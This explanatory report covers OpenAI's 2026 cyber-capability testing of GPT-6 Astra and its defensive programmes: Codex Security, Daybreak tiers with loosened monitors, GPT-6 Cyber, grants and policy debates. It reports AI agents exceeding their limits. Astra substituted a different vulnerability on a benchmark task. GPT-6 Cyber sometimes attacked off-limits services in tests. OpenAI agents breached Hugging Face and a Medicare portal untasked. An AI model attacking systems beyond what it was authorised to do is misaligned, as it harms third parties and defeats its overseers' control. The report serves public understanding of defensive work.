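The next model, GPT-6 Astra, had that ability. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Further tests established that the model meets the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

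One piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted this result because Astra may have learned about the vulnerabilities in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit its assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

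The stronger evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts tested the model on a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents.

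After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench at the same time, because models had saturated both.

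Irregular also saw a large improvement, but not on the hardest problems. Its FrontierCyber test uses current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database and a modern phone. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra exploited a common browser in this test, but with the sandbox switched off.

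This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the model exploiting a hardened browser and operating system within two days. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power. Either way, the published evidence doesn't fully meet the Critical definition. OpenAI has described complete exploits of two hardened systems, but the definition requires "many". It also hasn't published a direct demonstration of the other way to qualify, a novel attack carried out from start to finish. Because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, it's reasonable to infer that the model could exploit many hardened systems, but OpenAI hasn't published direct evidence of this.

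## The defensive programmes and what became of them

Most of the December 2025 post was about defence. OpenAI argued that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge, so withholding it would hurt both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to patch a program or from someone who plans to break into it. Vetting users wouldn't be enough either, since cybersecurity affects almost every field and far more people have a good reason to ask than OpenAI could check.

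OpenAI relies on several imperfect safeguards at once. It trains its models to refuse requests that would clearly enable abuse. Monitoring systems look for suspicious activity and can block an answer or send the request to a less capable model. Human and automated reviewers decide whether to act against an account, based on how serious the activity was and whether the user has done it before. Outside red teams try to get past all these defences together, as a well-resourced attacker would.

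OpenAI also promised defenders a code-scanning agent, special access to its models, an advisory council, joint work with other AI companies, and grants. By late 2026 the scanner, the access programme and the grants were far larger, but the council had left no public record.

### Aardvark

Aardvark, which was in private beta in December, is an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. It first reads the whole codebase and writes a threat model, which describes what the software needs to protect and how its design does so. It then checks each new code change against the threat model. When it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated environment, which helps weed out false alarms. It then proposes a patch for a person to review.

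According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent ran on GPT-5 and found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of test codebases. So GPT-5, which scored only 27% on CTF challenges, was already useful to defenders, who have the source code and don't need to complete an attack. But the 92% figure doesn't account for false alarms, and engineers soon stop reading reports that are usually wrong.

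On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and began offering it to business and university customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex Security* reports that it had flagged 792 critical vulnerabilities in the previous 30 days, or about one for every 1,500 code changes it scanned. False alarms had fallen by more than half during the beta.

The totals were much larger by June. SQ Magazine's *OpenAI expands Daybreak* reports more than 70,000 findings that human reviewers had marked as fixed, and over 500,000 further fixes that the system had verified automatically. The 70,000 figure is more trustworthy because people confirmed those fixes. All these numbers come from OpenAI, though, and they don't show how many of the flaws an attacker would have found. Outsiders can more easily check entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but the agent had only 14 by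 March.

OpenAI had also promised free coverage for "select" non-commercial open-source projects. By April more than 1,000 projects had received free scanning, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

### From trusted access to GPT-6 Cyber

In December 2025 OpenAI was planning to give qualifying defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities, but hadn't decided which capabilities to restrict. It launched the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. Individuals could verify their identity so that the safeguards interfered less with their work. Researchers who needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only group.

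In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also started training models for them, a step beyond what the December post had suggested. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuses fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and can analyse compiled software without its source code. By August, OpenAI was training a model specifically to find zero-days and build exploits.

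OpenAI combined this work in a service called Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models without the monitors that block cyber requests, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers the specialised models, for tasks such as simulating attacks. OpenAI has usually limited the newest specialised model to a small group at first. According to CyberMaterial, about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber.

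| Release in 2026 | Specialised model | Initial access |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated version | About 30 partners |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red users |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A small group of Daybreak Red customers |

Refusals were a problem for defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes them as common across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

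Removing the monitors made little difference for these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training made it refuse nearly all of them anyway. Daybreak Blue presumably helps more with ordinary defensive work that the monitors block by mistake. In Daybreak Red, where the model refuses very little, safety depends much more on verifying who users are and monitoring what they do. OpenAI does both and requires legal attestations. Since September, it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

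GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of Astra and has the same Critical rating. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many exploits. The Linux exploits require an ordinary account on the machine, so an attacker could use them to extend a break-in but not to start one.

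Reports differ on how many of these flaws are now fixed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) says the software's owners have patched them all, while Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026) says Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has fixed "many". Riley also reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber stronger than Astra on long, multi-step tasks but broadly comparable on others. OpenAI claimed a larger advantage.

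OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. It tested this by giving the model a hard task in an environment that included easily hacked services that were off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in no runs when it also had safety instructions. But CyberScoop reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, which also inspired the test, so the model may do less well in situations that look different.

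### The council, the Forum and the grants

The Frontier Risk Council was supposed to bring experienced defenders into OpenAI to advise on the line between useful capability and potential misuse. OpenAI promised to share more "soon". There seems to be no later public record of the council's members, launch or publications, and the company's 2026 action plan doesn't mention it. OpenAI may have consulted such people privately. It did hold meetings with utilities, local governments and community banks, but those were about helping defenders use its tools. The distinction between useful capability and misuse became more important during the year, because OpenAI had to make it each time it decided what belonged in Daybreak Blue and what belonged in Red.

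OpenAI's work with the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI companies, is also hard to assess. In December the aim was a shared understanding of how attackers might use AI and what was holding them back. By April OpenAI also wanted companies to use the Forum, or something like it, to quickly share signs of actual abuse, but it reported no results from the earlier work. The most visible cooperation was OpenAI's open letter in late August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its more than 150 signatories included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

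The grant programme grew the most. In its December post, OpenAI said only that it planned to explore grants. In February it committed $10 million in credits for using its models, for teams with a record of fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April it repeated the figure but did not describe what recipients had achieved.

On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for defenders (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Organisations such as water systems, electricity grids, local governments and community banks get priority. Much of the money will pay for OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company is probably well below $1 billion. OpenAI aims for defenders to use the support within six months, so it's too early to judge the results.

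### How the policy changed

OpenAI set out a broader policy on 29 April 2026 in an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. The December post had mostly been about balancing help for defenders against the risk of misuse, while the plan put more weight on speed. OpenAI argued that advanced hacking capabilities would almost certainly spread around the world and that criminals could already do real harm with mid-range models. It concluded that the best response was to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt.

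OpenAI's plan, "controlled acceleration", called for stricter vetting and monitoring of users of more powerful or permissive models, and allowed OpenAI to reduce or remove their access if the risk grew. OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few chosen organisations. The plan also gave governments a much larger role than the December post had. OpenAI wanted them to identify the most important systems to protect and to lead a real-time centre for sharing information about threats.

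Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasts the plan with Anthropic's tighter control of access. The difference was smaller in practice than this suggests, because OpenAI gave its strongest specialised models to small groups first and Anthropic had a three-tier access programme by October.

The argument from speed also implies that vetting can achieve only so much. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the blog post *The Defender’s Window* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a few months behind the best models in cyber capability. If so, restricting access mainly gives defenders a few extra months, which help only if they fix things in that time. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called on governments to legally require AI developers, the companies that host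 or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control.

### Objections to the programmes

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) considers restricted access a practical response to a model that can both attack and defend, but worries about who it leaves out. O'Shei argues that large companies get a head start, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on lack corporate security budgets and end up "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools".

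OpenAI has a decent reply to this, since it scans many open-source projects for free, accepts individuals into Daybreak and includes open-source maintainers in its $1 billion commitment. But maintainers still have to find time to review each report and patch, and free scanning can add to that work.

Small hospitals and water utilities often can't run such models themselves, so OpenAI relies on intermediaries to reach them. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security companies and consultancies use the models on their customers' behalf and keep control of the access. An intermediary with access to hundreds of customers is an attractive target, and TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that the arrangement shifts more of the oversight risk onto intermediaries. The article cites a report by the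 security company Guardz in which abuse of remote-management software, which such intermediaries commonly use, made up 26% of detections.

In the autumn, individual defenders complained after OpenAI told them it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared their work would train products that competed with their own businesses. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

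OpenAI also makes money from the threat it warns about. Shao reports that the company sees cybersecurity as an important way to sell more to businesses, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) raises the possibility that Codex Security will take customers from established security firms. CPO Magazine calls OpenAI "perhaps most directly responsible" for the change in the threat, though it adds that the company doesn't exempt itself from scrutiny.

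This conflict of interest gives more reason to distrust OpenAI's figures about its own products than to dismiss the warning. Irregular's tests also found that Astra could discover zero-days, and many companies that compete with OpenAI signed the August letter. Brockman even advised readers to consider competitors' tools.

Safeguards can also fail, and some of the most serious failures of 2026 involved no malicious user. The December post dealt with misuse by people, but OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to target it. In June another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Vetting customers does nothing to prevent breaches of this kind. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also covered containing models during research and monitoring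 them when staff use them.
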